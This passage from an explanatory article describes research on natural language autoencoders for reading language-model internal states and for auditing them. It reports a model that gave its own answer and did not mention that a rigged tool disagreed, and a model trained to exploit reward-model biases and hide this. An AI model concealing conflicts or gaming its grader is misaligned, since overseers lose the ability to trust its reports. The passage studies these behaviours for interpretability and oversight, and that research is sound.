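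In one case, researchers used the autoencoder to find the simple reason for an answer that the model had not explained. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculating tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier result. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network affect one another, confirmed this.

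Another test is relevant to the worry that a model might have a slight tilt that never appears in its reasoning. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's odd behavior without seeing its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they did not find significantly more of the individual biases. The model had also read invented documents describing the biases, so it already had a concept that the autoencoder could put into words. The network might contain no such description of a tilt that a model picked up from thousands of separate research results.

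### Do the words give the grounds?

The descriptions also contain made-up details. In a test with a rhyming couplet, they referred to lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model had read, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

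Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal cannot close this gap. A description has to identify an internal state, but it does not have to be right about what the state does. Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the second network can rebuild the state from the first half alone, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

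Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that some descriptions capture causes. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and pushed the model's internal state in the corresponding direction, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the output, but point out that the evidence for this comes from the experiment rather than the reconstruction score. They add that researchers can run such checks on ordinary behavior, but have no known answer to compare with for hidden goals, which researchers most want to detect. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues that a claim can pass the reconstruction test even if the model itself is not sensitive to whether the claim is true.

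More training does not reliably improve the descriptions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it made them more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen slowed the growth of unsupported details by training the network to describe a range of possible internal states instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the descriptions draw on several layers and tokens at once, which improved the results and reduced false claims. They also found that long training can make autoencoders worse at some of the tasks auditors need them for.

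An overseer might prefer to ask a direct question, such as why the model chose B, and have it answered from the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained networks to do this and found that rewording a question could change the scores by ten percentage points. The networks also gave confident, made-up answers. One network was given a state from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and produced a theory about memorable brand names.

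Even an accurate description would probably leave out most of the grounds for a judgment like "approach B looks more promising". An autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it cannot reveal the algorithm that produced that representation. The description might mention a preference for B and the drawbacks of A. If a million cues had contributed, listing them at one token each would fill 2,000 descriptions of the maximum length, and a reader still wouldn't know how much weight to give each cue in the next decision.

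Christiano's score suggests a test of whether such descriptions teach people anything. Researchers could give specialists descriptions of a model's internal states as it compared hundreds of pairs of research ideas, and tell them which ideas won. The specialists would then judge new pairs without descriptions. The pairs must be new because a description that simply named the idea the model rated higher would improve the specialists' scores on the old pairs without teaching them how to choose.
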